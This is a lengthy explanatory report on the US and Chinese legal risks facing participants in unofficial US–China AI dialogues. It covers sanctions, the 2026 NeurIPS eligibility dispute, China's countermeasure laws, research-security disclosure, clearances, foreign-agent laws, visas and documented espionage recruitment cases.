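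The exemption covers information but not the costs of delivering it in person, so it doesn't permit paying for a flight. OFAC also reads it as protecting only works that already exist, so it doesn't cover commissioned writing or substantial improvements to someone else's text. Nor does it override the export controls on technology. It also doesn't cover every sanctions program, because some rest partly on statutes other than IEEPA. OFAC says, for example, that it does not apply to people sanctioned under the main US counterterrorism order. Sanctioned Chinese hackers and technology companies usually come under programs that rest on IEEPA, so their American contacts have a better claim to the exemption.

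Until 2024, OFAC held that giving an SDN an audience was itself a service. The Foundation for Global Political Exchange, an American nonprofit, ran small conferences in Beirut where participants met Lebanese politicians. In April 2022 it asked OFAC for permission to include five speakers, three of them SDNs and two with ties to Hezbollah. OFAC refused that December. The foundation sued a year later, arguing among other things that the refusal violated the First Amendment. On 8 November 2024, OFAC withdrew the refusal and told the foundation it didn't need permission.

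Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024) lists four reasons for OFAC's change of position. The foundation would have no financial transactions with the speakers or for their benefit. It would give them no transport, lodging, fee or anything else of value. It was organizing the event on its own initiative and not for a sanctioned person. Nobody would give or receive specialized training or assistance.

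The condition on training may be the hardest for AI dialogues to meet. A former official from a sanctioned company who explains how Beijing sees the risk of an accidental war is doing roughly what the speakers in Beirut were to do. But an engineer from the same company who spends the afternoon learning how an American lab tests its models is probably receiving training.

Lawyers disagree somewhat about how broadly the letter applies. Hogan Lovells' *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation in public* argues that OFAC decided a narrow question about a public conference to settle one lawsuit, and did not rely on the information exemption. But the Beirut meetings were small, so they were more like a Track II dialogue than the word "conference" suggests. TURBOFAC, a database of sanctions rulings, records a later letter, on a 2025 case, that again confirms an American may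 host an SDN as a speaker. OFAC therefore seems to be keeping to its new position, but an organizer whose facts differ should still request its own letter. OFAC also warned that sanctioned people have used conferences to recruit attendees and collect intelligence on them.

Writing a document with an SDN is riskier than listening to one speak. In 2004 OFAC dropped a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that the IEEE, a US-based engineering society, could then continue reviewing and copyediting work from Iran, Cuba and three other countries. Those authors were affected only because of where they lived, whereas the Treasury has singled out each SDN by name. Track II dialogues often end with joint recommendations, and drafting them with an SDN means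 creating a new text together, which goes further than copyediting. If an SDN attends, the organizer should keep him out of the drafting group unless OFAC has approved his participation in it.

### How NeurIPS confused the lists

A US organizer can easily get this wrong, as the San Diego foundation that runs NeurIPS did in March 2026. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the world's largest AI conferences, and Tsinghua University had more papers there in 2025 than any other institution. On 23 March the foundation published a handbook for the 2026 conference in Sydney, in which it said it could not provide services, including "peer review, editing, and publishing", to organizations under US sanctions.

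NeurIPS had previously excluded only SDNs, but this time its handbook linked to a government search tool that covers several lists. According to WIRED, these included the Entity List and a list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, so the new rule would have excluded researchers from Huawei and Tencent who regularly present at NeurIPS. A Chinese press report, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026), also confused the lists, describing the new rule as a ban on SDNs, which was the old rule.

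Two days later the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers or do academic work for NeurIPS. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reported that the Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential government-affiliated body, accused the organizers of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange". It stopped funding trips to the 2026 conference and said it would not count papers there as representative achievements in applications for its grants.

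The protest extended beyond China. At least six scholars publicly turned down senior reviewing roles, including Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review papers, though neither her employer nor her nationality put her on any list.

The foundation apologized on 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and admitted that the tool covered far more than the law required. It replaced the link and rewrote the clause, so researchers at Huawei and SenseTime could submit papers again.

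NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page still bars submissions from SDNs and from anyone whom the foundation reasonably believes "represents or is affiliated with" one. It doesn't explain how close an affiliation has to be. It also calls peer review for SDNs "strictly prohibited", which is more categorical than OFAC's decisions of 2004 and 2024 suggest. The foundation may have good reason to be careful, because neither decision was about reviewing an SDN's paper. But the page also places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, which casts doubt on how carefully its legal content was checked.

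CAST did not reverse its decision after the American organizers corrected their mistake and apologized, so the mistake continued to affect Chinese researchers. The China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) said CAST would still recognize the academic influence of NeurIPS papers that Chinese scholarly societies had fairly evaluated. But a Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers in case it looked "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

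Something very similar had happened seven years earlier. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing and editing papers for its journals. Chinese academics protested, and the China Computer Federation suspended some of its cooperation. The IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified that the listing didn't require it. In both cases, the organization seems to have treated a match on a US list as a reason to exclude people without checking what that list forbade. A tool that searches several lists is useful, but its users have to check which list a match came from.

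### China's own lists

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows the government to penalize foreigners who help carry out what it considers discriminatory measures against China. The government can put them on a countermeasures list, freeze their property in China, refuse them visas and forbid people in China to deal with them. Article 12 also lets Chinese citizens and organizations sue anyone who carries out such measures and harms their lawful interests. The Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune counted 153 organizations and people on the countermeasures list between December 2022 and June 2026. China has since removed some of them or given them a reprieve.

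In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added a broader measure, Decree No. 835. According to a translation by CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, the council had approved the text on 27 March, the day NeurIPS apologized. The timing must be a coincidence, since drafting would have started well before the conference published its handbook.

Under the decree, China's Ministry of Justice examines a foreign measure that applies outside the borders of the state that adopted it. The ministry considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has a proper connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens. If the ministry identifies the measure as improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. The ministry can then order a particular person or organization to stop, and victims can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

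Government departments can also put foreigners who promote or take part in the measure on a new "malicious entity list". The consequences include entry bans, frozen assets, fines and a ban on cooperation with anyone in China. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that these can extend to organizations that a listed person controls or helps to run. Listing one board member could therefore affect a whole think tank. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) adds that the word "promote", which is absent from the 2021 law, suggests that people who lobby for sanctions could be listed too. American policy experts who attend dialogues sometimes testify in Congress for tougher controls on China, and the text seems broad enough to cover them.

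On 5 August 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce used the older law against seven US organizations. It accused six of supporting American sanctions over forced labor in Xinjiang: Applied DNA Sciences, Stratum Reservoir, Altana Technologies, the Responsible Business Alliance, Verite Group and Human Rights in China, a New York nonprofit. The seventh, Compliance Testing LLC, had helped the US communications regulator with measures against Chinese equipment, according to CTILS's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures*.

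People and organizations in China may no longer do business or cooperate with the seven. The order against the six does not freeze assets or ban entry, but "cooperation" is a broad term. Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China's Countermeasure List* notes that the rules under the 2021 law extend it to education, science and technology, and that it need not involve payment. On a strict reading, the ban also covers foreigners while they are in China. An American who runs a session in Beijing with Human Rights in China could therefore be breaking Chinese law, even though both are American.

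A meeting in Boston is safer for the American host than for its Chinese guests. The host is outside China and can invite whom it likes, but a professor from Shanghai works for a university inside China, which might reasonably worry that appearing on a joint program with Human Rights in China counts as cooperation. Organizers should show Chinese participants the full list of partners and speakers before they commit, so that they can check with their employers.

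### Can obeying US law break Chinese law?

Suppose an American think tank and a Beijing university plan a dialogue in Beijing, and the university proposes an engineer whose employer is on the US Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. The think tank refuses to include him because of US sanctions.

As Chinese law is written, this could expose the think tank to legal action. Debevoise reads the ban in Decree No. 835 as covering foreigners as well as Chinese. The engineer's employer could also try to sue under the 2021 law, which doesn't require the Justice Ministry to identify the American measure first. The authorities could act against any office or bank account the think tank has in China, or against its people who visit regularly.

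A lawsuit would succeed only if several conditions were met, though. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Countermeasures Regulation* emphasizes that the decree requires a foreign measure to be identified before any other step, and White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* notes that the decree names no particular measure. The ministry "may" announce what it identifies, so the lack of an announcement doesn't guarantee that a measure is safe to follow. A plaintiff would also have to show that the refusal harmed a lawful interest, and it is hard to see what lawful interest anyone has in an invitation they never received. The case would be stronger if the think tank had signed a contract with the engineer's company, or taken its sponsorship money, and then backed out.

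The Chinese authorities have used these powers, but not against conference organizers in any reported case. The Justice Ministry's two known findings under the decree, in May and August 2026, both concerned European Union investigations into foreign subsidies. A Commerce Ministry order of 2 May, issued under separate rules from 2021, forbids Chinese citizens and organizations to recognize or comply with the American SDN listings of five oil refineries. If the engineer came from one of those refineries, the Beijing university would be the one in trouble if it agreed to exclude him.

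The most worrying precedent for foreigners is a Shanghai court's order that a Singaporean shipping company compensate a Hong Kong company, even though the contract was under Singaporean law. The shipping company had refused to deliver goods worth 4.99 million yuan because the Chinese sender was under foreign sanctions. China's Supreme People's Court published the ruling as a model case in June 2026, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). Unlike the shipping company, most dialogue organizers have neither cargo nor a contract, but the court clearly didn't accept compliance with foreign sanctions as an excuse.

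The NeurIPS affair suggests the opposite. The 2021 law was already in force when the foundation announced in writing that it would exclude Chinese institutions because of US sanctions. Chinese bodies responded with a boycott and funding cuts, but nobody is known to have brought a legal claim. That was before Decree No. 835 took effect, so it is only modestly reassuring. The legal risk of quietly leaving one person off a guest list looks low at present. Publishing a rule against whole institutions is much riskier, and an organizer that did so would probably lose its Chinese partners well before any court case.

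The conflict is also narrow because US law rarely requires an organizer to exclude anyone. An American who bars Huawei staff because of the Entity List takes on the Chinese risk when US law doesn't require the exclusion. Even with an SDN, US law clearly prohibits only paying his costs, training him or doing business with him. In Beijing, the think tank could probably let the engineer attend if he speaks about policy and his employer pays for his hotel and meals. This would hardly work in Boston, because an American hotel couldn't take the money.

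### Asking for permission

Article 6 of the *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Xinhua, 2026) lets Chinese citizens and organizations that really need to comply with a prohibited foreign measure apply to the Ministry of Justice for an exemption. They have to give the facts, their reasons and the scope of what they need to do. Foreigners can't apply, so an American organizer would depend on its Chinese co-host or on a subsidiary in China. Debevoise thinks it is too early to tell whether such exemptions will become routine or stay rare.

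Foreigners can make two other applications. Zheng, Ying and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that a person or organization under countermeasures can ask the responsible department to suspend, change or lift them, usually by showing that the offending conduct has stopped. Anyone who needs to deal with a listed party can apply for permission to the department that imposed the restrictions. The rules under the 2021 law contain a similar procedure, which a Beijing university would need to use before working with Human Rights in China.

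On the American side, OFAC can issue a license or a letter of guidance, and BIS can license technology for an organization on the Entity List, but neither process is quick. The foundation that wanted to hold its conference in Beirut in summer 2022 applied that April and got a favorable answer more than two years after the event. Organizers who expect a proposed guest to raise legal problems should therefore screen the guest list before sending invitations, while they can still choose someone else, change who pays or drop the technical session.

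## Can taking part count against someone in the United States?

Attending a dialogue with Chinese experts is legal in the United States, and no one is known to have gone to prison there for it. Participants get into trouble over related matters, such as leaving a Chinese university title off a grant application or not reporting a trip to a security office. How much they have to report depends mainly on whether they have federal research funding or a security clearance. A think-tank analyst with neither has almost no paperwork to file with the government, while a professor who has a science grant and also advises the Pentagon has two sets of forms to fill in.

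### What grant holders must disclose

Research security refers to rules and investigations meant to stop foreign states from improperly obtaining or influencing research. The main document, a January 2021 presidential memorandum called NSPM-33, directs the agencies that fund science to collect much the same information from every researcher: jobs and appointments, other research support, and any role in a foreign government's talent recruitment program. Congress put a similar requirement in the defense authorization act for 2021.

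Under the guidance that implements the memorandum, a researcher has to list visiting, adjunct and honorary positions, even unpaid ones. A researcher who receives a "guest professor" certificate from a Chinese host at the closing banquet therefore has to list that position on the form.

An honorarium for a single talk is usually not research support, so researchers usually leave it off grant applications. They may still need to tell their university about it. Grantees of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must tell their university about work-related payments of more than $5,000 a year from one source. They may leave out lecture fees from American universities, but not from Chinese ones.

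Applicants have to list a research trip on the application if an outside body pays for it. Three days of policy discussion in Beijing wouldn't normally count as a research trip. But NIH grantees have to report work trips that a foreign organization pays for, and many universities want staff to register foreign travel before they leave.

Knowingly making a false statement on these forms that matters to the funder is a crime with a sentence of up to five years in prison, but making an honest mistake is not a crime.

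The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 goes beyond disclosure and bars members of a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from federal research awards. A program counts as malign if a body in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea gives a researcher something of value, such as cash, free travel or an honorific title, in return for certain commitments. These include recruiting other researchers, handing over intellectual property without permission and hiding the arrangement from an employer. A free flight to Beijing in return for a talk doesn't fit this definition, but a flight and a visiting chair probably do if the professor must send over two doctoral students a year in return.

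The act also exempts scholarly presentations and international conferences that involve an open, reciprocal exchange of scientific information. This exemption doesn't apply if the organizer is on a Pentagon list of problematic foreign institutions, which has included Beihang University in Beijing. Someone who attends a Beihang event can't rely on the exemption, but attending doesn't automatically make them part of a malign program, because the definition of one must still be met.

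Funders became much stricter in 2026. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, used to consider projects with restricted Chinese institutions case by case. In July it moved to a full ban that also covers those institutions' employees, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). A month later, China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) described a proposed federal rule that critics said could bring US and Chinese science close to "near-complete decoupling". China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper and has good reason to exaggerate such fears, but American universities have made similar complaints.

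The Pentagon has also ordered 30 universities to review their existing foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, Peck reported in October in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, reports that more than 80 collaborations ended as a result. The committee investigates China's ruling Communist Party and favors tighter rules, so it treats this as a success.

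None of this forbids a conversation, but dialogues often produce joint papers, and funders' rules on those can be stricter than export law. An American can often lawfully write a paper with a colleague at a lab on the Entity List, but if an NSF grant funded her share of the work, she could now lose the grant over the paper.

### The SAFE Research Act and its successor

Congress nearly imposed a broader restriction in 2025. Moolenaar's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) proposed adding the SAFE Research Act to the annual defense bill. The act would have barred federal research awards to anyone who was affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" or had research collaborators who were. According to COSSA's *ICYMI*, a bulletin from an association of social scientists, the Defense Department would have kept the list of hostile entities, and researchers would have had to cut their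 ties at least five years before they could receive funding again.

For dialogue participants, the disclosure rules in the bill mattered as much as the ban. The Association of American Universities (AAU) objected that researchers would have to report conference participation, personal travel and gifts of any value, and that nobody had explained how the government would use the information. AAVMC (2025), an association of veterinary colleges, predicted that the act would "end all engagement" with universities in countries such as China. That is probably an exaggeration, since the bill regulated federal awards and not privately funded work, but few American research universities could do without federal awards.

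The House passed the act as part of its 2026 defense bill, but the Senate's version didn't contain it, and negotiators left it out of the final text, which became law. The American Institute of Physics reported that the American Physical Society and the main university associations had opposed the act. The final text did extend existing limits on federal support for some international collaborations, according to *NDAA Text Released, Vote Expected Wednesday*.

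Supporters then turned to a new bill, the U.S. Senate's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act, dated 14 May. It would restrict federally funded collaboration with organizations on US restricted lists, extending something like the NSF's ban to all agencies. In mid-October the House committee's chairman was still urging Congress to pass it.

New research-security rules could pass as part of the 2027 defense bill. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*). In the Senate, only the Armed Services Committee had approved a text by mid-October (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), and senators were still disputing the bill's contents on 12 November (Ioanes 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel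 tech measure from defense bill*). Anyone planning a federally funded project with Chinese partners in 2027 would do well to read the research-security sections of the final act before signing anything.

### Security clearances

People with access to classified information have to report much more. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since 2017, requires them to submit an itinerary and get approval before unofficial foreign travel, though official business is exempt. Serving officials who attend a Track 1.5 meeting "in a personal capacity" should therefore ask whether the trip still counts as official. If it doesn't, they need approval.

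They also have to report unofficial contact with anyone they know or suspect to be from a foreign intelligence service. They must report any continuing relationship with a foreigner that involves affection or personal obligation, and any contact in which they exchange personal information with a foreigner. Casual public contact is exempt. Debating a Chinese professor at a conference probably counts as casual, but exchanging WeChat messages about each other's children for a year does not. Some agencies have stricter rules, so participants should ask their security officer instead of relying on the directive's wording.

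People don't lose a security clearance just for having contact with Chinese experts. Officials consider how close the relationship is and whether a foreign state could use it to pressure the person, and they count any attempt to hide it against them. Someone who loses a clearance can appeal within the government, but courts almost never review whether the decision was right.

The reporting duties end when a clearance lapses, but the duty to protect classified information lasts for life. Many retired officials keep a clearance for consulting work and forget that the travel rules still apply. The Constitution's ban on foreign emoluments also requires retired career military officers to get approval before they accept a job or speaking fees from a foreign government, which can include a state university such as Tsinghua.

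Younger participants may care more about clearances they don't have yet. The SF-86, the long-standing questionnaire for national security jobs, asks about contacts with foreign governments and about conferences abroad over the previous seven years. A graduate student who takes notes at a dialogue in Shanghai may have to list it when she applies to the State Department, and a record of the dates, agenda and names will help her do so.

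### The Tellis case

Meetings with Chinese officials can also turn up in an investigation of something else. On 11 October 2025, the FBI arrested Ashley Tellis, a scholar of India and Asian security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Tellis also advised the State Department, worked as a Pentagon contractor and held a top-secret clearance. In the Justice Department's announcement, *Government Employee Arrested for Unlawful Retention of National Defense Information*, officials accused him of taking home more than a thousand pages of classified documents, some of which agents found in trash bags in the basement. The announcement does not mention Chinese officials.

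The FBI's affidavit in the Tellis case cites his dinners with Chinese officials. The Standard's *Arrested US adviser on India to contest allegations in documents case*, a Reuters report, describes one to which Tellis allegedly brought a manila envelope that he did not appear to have when he left. American Kahani, an Indian-American magazine, dates that dinner to September 2022 and lists three later ones. In April 2023 someone overheard the diners discussing "emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence", and in September 2025 the officials gave Tellis a red gift bag.

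Someone evidently sat close enough to Tellis to overhear him, and The Washington Times (2025) inferred that agents noticed him during routine surveillance of Chinese embassy staff. This seems plausible, and it would mean that the FBI can start a file on an American simply because he had dinner with someone who already has one. The newspaper also reported that the FBI thought he had shared information with Chinese officials for years, but prosecutors never charged him with that. In February 2026 a grand jury indicted him on 11 counts of keeping documents and none of passing them on, according to New Kerala's *Indian-American Scholar Ashley Tellis Indicted on 11 Espionage Act Counts* (2026). His lawyers rejected any suggestion that he had worked for a foreign adversary.

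Judge Michael Nachmanoff dismissed the case against Ashley Tellis on 16 April 2026. IANS's *Indian American expert Ashley Tellis espionage case dismissed by US judge* (2026) explains that prosecutors had used a part of the Espionage Act that covers people with unauthorized possession of documents, but had alleged in the indictment that the government entrusted him with the material. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so prosecutors can charge him again under another provision, though they don't appear to have done so.

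Nachmanoff based his ruling on the choice of statute and did not decide whether Tellis had handled the documents properly. Without the documents there would have been no charge, so the case is not an example of someone being prosecuted for talking to Chinese officials. But the dinners made the accusation look far worse in the press. By the time the judge ruled, Carnegie had put Tellis on leave and he had spent months on strict bail. Someone who holds a clearance and dines with Chinese diplomats would be wise to report the dinner the next day and to decline any gift or hand it over.

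### Acting for a foreign government

People who take ideas from a dialogue back to Washington worry about three older laws. Each covers different conduct, and agreeing with a Chinese participant violates none of them.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 applies to people who try to influence US policy or public opinion at the order or request of a "foreign principal", or under its direction or control. A foreign principal can be a private organization abroad as well as a government, so a Chinese university qualifies. The act can apply even if no money changes hands, and its exemption for academic work doesn't cover political activities. Suppose a delegate comes home from Beijing with joint recommendations and briefs Senate staff on them because she thinks they are sensible. She doesn't have to register under FARA. If she arranges the briefings because her Chinese co-host asked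 her to, she may have to, and willfully failing to register can mean five years in prison. American courts have held that a "request" is firmer than a plea, but it is hard to say how much firmer.

In July 2024 prosecutors used the act to charge Sue Mi Terry, a think-tank scholar of Korea and former CIA analyst, with working as an unregistered agent of South Korea. They alleged that South Korean intelligence officers had bought her designer handbags and meals and put about $37,000 into a program she ran, and that she wrote articles and arranged meetings at their request. She pleaded not guilty.

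Section 951 of the federal criminal code, sometimes called "espionage lite", applies to anyone who agrees to act inside the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. The maximum sentence is ten years. A request isn't enough under this section, but the work need not be political or involve secrets. In August 2024 a New York jury convicted Shujun Wang, a Chinese-American scholar who had informed on dissidents for the MSS, partly under this section. A dialogue participant would come close to violating it if he agreed to find out for a Chinese official which congressional aides support chip controls, and kept reporting back.

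In February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA and section 951 only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. That should reassure most participants, but the Justice Department can withdraw the instruction at any time, and the laws have not changed.

No one has been convicted under the Logan Act of 1799, the law that sounds most threatening, and prosecutors have obtained only two indictments, in 1803 and 1852. The Act forbids American citizens to deal with a foreign government without authority if they intend to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat American measures. Read literally, it might cover a good deal of Track II diplomacy. Politicians mostly use it to accuse each other. A court today might well find it unconstitutionally vague, and officials who rely on Track II talks for ideas have little reason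 to test it.

### The China Initiative

Many Chinese-born scientists in the United States judge all these rules by their memory of the China Initiative. The Justice Department started it in November 2018 to pursue trade-secret theft and economic espionage, and later used it against academics who had not disclosed ties to China.

The department never defined which cases belonged to the program. Reporters at MIT Technology Review reconstructed a list in December 2021 and found 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Roughly a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, though many of the others were in China, where American courts could not try them. Nearly 90 percent of all defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets, while 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant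 an undisclosed appointment or grant.

The research cases went badly for the government. In January 2021 it charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, with hiding Chinese affiliations when he applied for an Energy Department grant. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, after Energy Department officials indicated that he hadn't been required to disclose the affiliations and that they wouldn't have affected the grant. Some of the money treated as suspicious had gone to MIT under a university agreement, not to Chen.

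Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee was the first academic to go on trial under the program. An FBI agent admitted in court that he had used false information in pursuing Hu. The jury could not agree, and the judge acquitted Hu. Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was convicted at trial, but the trial judge threw out most of the verdict and an appeals court reversed the remaining conviction in 2024. The government did convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied to investigators about his part in China's Thousand Talents recruitment program and had not paid tax on his Chinese income. Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, served two days in jail and six months of home confinement.

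Investigations that never reached a court did more damage. Science reported in 2023 that NIH had raised concerns with universities about 246 scientists since 2018, most of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs. Almost none faced criminal charges.

Researchers have tried to measure the effect on others in two surveys. Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists at American universities in 2021. About half of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of the rest. The next winter, Yu Xie of Princeton and his colleagues surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those with experience of federal grants now avoided applying for them. People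 who feel threatened may be more likely to answer such surveys, which would inflate the percentages. Lee and Li's finding is harder to dismiss because they could compare scientists of Chinese descent with others who took the same survey.

Still, the government has serious reasons for scrutiny. In early 2022 FBI Director Christopher Wray said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology. The Justice Department has said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. The targets include AI. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for copying files about the company's AI chips and data centers while working with Chinese start-ups.

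Supporters also argue that undisclosed ties are common and can't all be clerical errors. *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), from the Select Committee on the CCP, accompanied more than 700 pages of NSF investigation records. The committee points to hidden appointments and Chinese salaries, some of which researchers left off their forms for years and across several awards.

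Critics reply that hiding a second salary is misconduct but doesn't show theft, and that universities and funders can deal with it without the FBI. They add that much of the research was going to be published anyway. University associations argue that broad bans would cut Americans off from fields in which China leads. According to AIP, they told Congress in 2025 that the Pentagon's project-by-project reviews already let it weigh such benefits against the risks.

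Both sides seem to be right about different people. The strongest espionage cases mostly involve company insiders who copied files, and those prosecutions would have gone ahead without a special program. The NSF records suggest that some academics deceived their funders. But we can infer little from either group about a professor who openly attends a dialogue and lists it on her forms. The program's record gives her reason to fear that investigators won't distinguish her from them.

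The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who then ran the department's national security division, said his review had found no racial bias in the cases, but that the program had created a harmful impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently. House Republicans have tried to bring it back. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a similar program under another name, but the bill died in the Senate. House appropriators took up the idea again in 2025, though the department doesn't appear to have formally revived the program. Since the initiative ended, pressure has come more from funders than from prosecutors, so an American academic today is more likely to lose a grant over a Chinese connection than to stand trial.

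### Chinese visitors

A Chinese participant first needs a visa, which a consular officer can refuse with little explanation. Courts almost never review the decision. Applicants in sensitive fields such as AI often go into "administrative processing", an extra security check that can last weeks or months, so someone who applies six weeks before a workshop may not get a visa until after it has ended.

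A proclamation of May 2020 also bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, its policy of applying civilian technology to military use. The ban doesn't cover the business visas that visitors usually use for short meetings. An organizer who invites a dialogue guest to stay on for three months as a visiting scholar may therefore bring the guest under the ban.

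US policy toward Chinese students swung sharply in 2025. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Within weeks President Trump said that Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them. Yet Gu, a 22-year-old philosophy student who gave AFP only his surname, was still turned away in Houston that month. He said that border officers questioned him for much of a 36-hour stay at the airport, asked about his links to the Communist Party, and sent him home with a five-year ban on returning. This is his account, but if a philosophy student with a university place and a valid visa can be treated this way, an AI researcher has reason to at least prepare for questions.

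Chinese policy scholars have had visa trouble before. In January 2018, FBI agents at Los Angeles airport cancelled the ten-year visa of Zhu Feng, an international relations professor at Nanjing University. The New York Times reported in 2019 that as many as 30 Chinese academics and policy experts had lost their visas or had them under review because the FBI suspected links to Chinese intelligence. Several were regular guests at American think tanks, the sort of people who attend Track II dialogues, and invitations from respected American hosts evidently didn't protect them.

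Questioning at the airport can also lead to a criminal case. Chengxuan Han, a doctoral student from Wuhan, landed in Detroit in June 2025 to work at a University of Michigan laboratory. She had earlier mailed packages of roundworm material to people there without the proper permits. Officers asked about the packages and found that she had deleted data from her phone before the trip, and prosecutors charged her with smuggling and with making false statements. She pleaded no contest, spent about three months in custody and left the country under a removal order. A dialogue guest is unlikely to have mailed biological material, but lying to an officer is a crime whatever the subject, and an evasive answer about an employer or a party membership could do more harm than a truthful one.

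Visitors have few rights before they are admitted. They generally can't insist on having a lawyer present during inspection, and an officer can turn them away if they won't answer questions. The FBI doesn't decide who enters, so a visitor whom its agents approach at a hotel may decline to talk to them or ask to have a lawyer there.

If an officer refuses a visitor entry at the airport and issues an expedited removal order, she generally can't return for five years. She can ask to withdraw her application to enter instead, and if the officer agrees, she goes home on the next flight without that ban.

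## How do intelligence services use unofficial dialogues?

Unofficial dialogues attract intelligence services for much the same reasons they attract participants. They bring together people with unpublished information, such as what a lab plans to release or which officials want tighter chip controls. Some participants have worked in government, and others expect to. Participants also have a respectable reason to stay in touch, so an intelligence officer who meets a retired official at a dialogue in Beijing can email him a month later without seeming suspicious.

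Intelligence services use unofficial dialogues to collect information, influence participants and recruit sources. Collection is probably the most common use and is often legal. A participant goes home and writes up what the other side said, and someone in government reads it. Influence means changing what participants believe, in the hope that they will pass those beliefs on to their own government. Recruitment means persuading someone to supply information in secret, and it is the use most likely to put a participant in prison.

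No public court case describes a recruitment that began at a US–China AI dialogue. The best-documented cases began at other academic or business events, or online. But the recruiters used invitations, commissioned papers and think-tank affiliations, which are all a normal part of dialogue participants' work.

### From an invitation to a secret

Chinese intelligence officers recruited Dickson Yeo, and he then recruited Americans. He agreed to these facts, set out in the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, when he pleaded guilty in 2020.

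Yeo was a Singaporean doctoral student who gave a talk in Beijing in 2015 on politics in Southeast Asia. Afterwards, several people who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to realize that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. One asked him to sign a contract with the Chinese military. He refused, but kept working for them. They wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt". In a hotel room in China, one of them asked him to find out about the US Commerce Department, artificial intelligence and the trade war. These topics are ordinary at a dialogue, so a participant might not find such questions strange.

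Yeo then used similar methods on Americans. In 2018 he advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 résumés. He lived in the Washington area for the first half of 2019 and went to think-tank events to look for people who might write for him. His handlers told him to learn whether a target was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children.

An Army officer at the Pentagon wrote Yeo a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. The officer believed it was for clients in Korea and elsewhere in Asia, and Yeo paid at least $2,000 into the officer's wife's bank account. A State Department employee wrote about a member of the cabinet, then worried that he would lose his pension if his employer found out. Yeo could have used that fear to pressure him. In November 2019 Yeo flew back to the United States to ask the Army officer for classified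 material, but agents stopped and arrested him at the airport. He was sentenced to 14 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*.

Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in Virginia, went from writing paid policy papers to sending classified documents in about three months, according to an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Green, 2017). A Chinese recruiter contacted Mallory on social media in February 2017 and introduced him to a "client" who claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Mallory flew to Shanghai in March and again in April. He wrote two short policy papers from open sources and his own knowledge, and collected $25,000 in cash. The client also gave him a phone for secret messages. In May, Mallory used it to send classified documents and wrote, "your object is to gain information,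 and my object is to be paid for."

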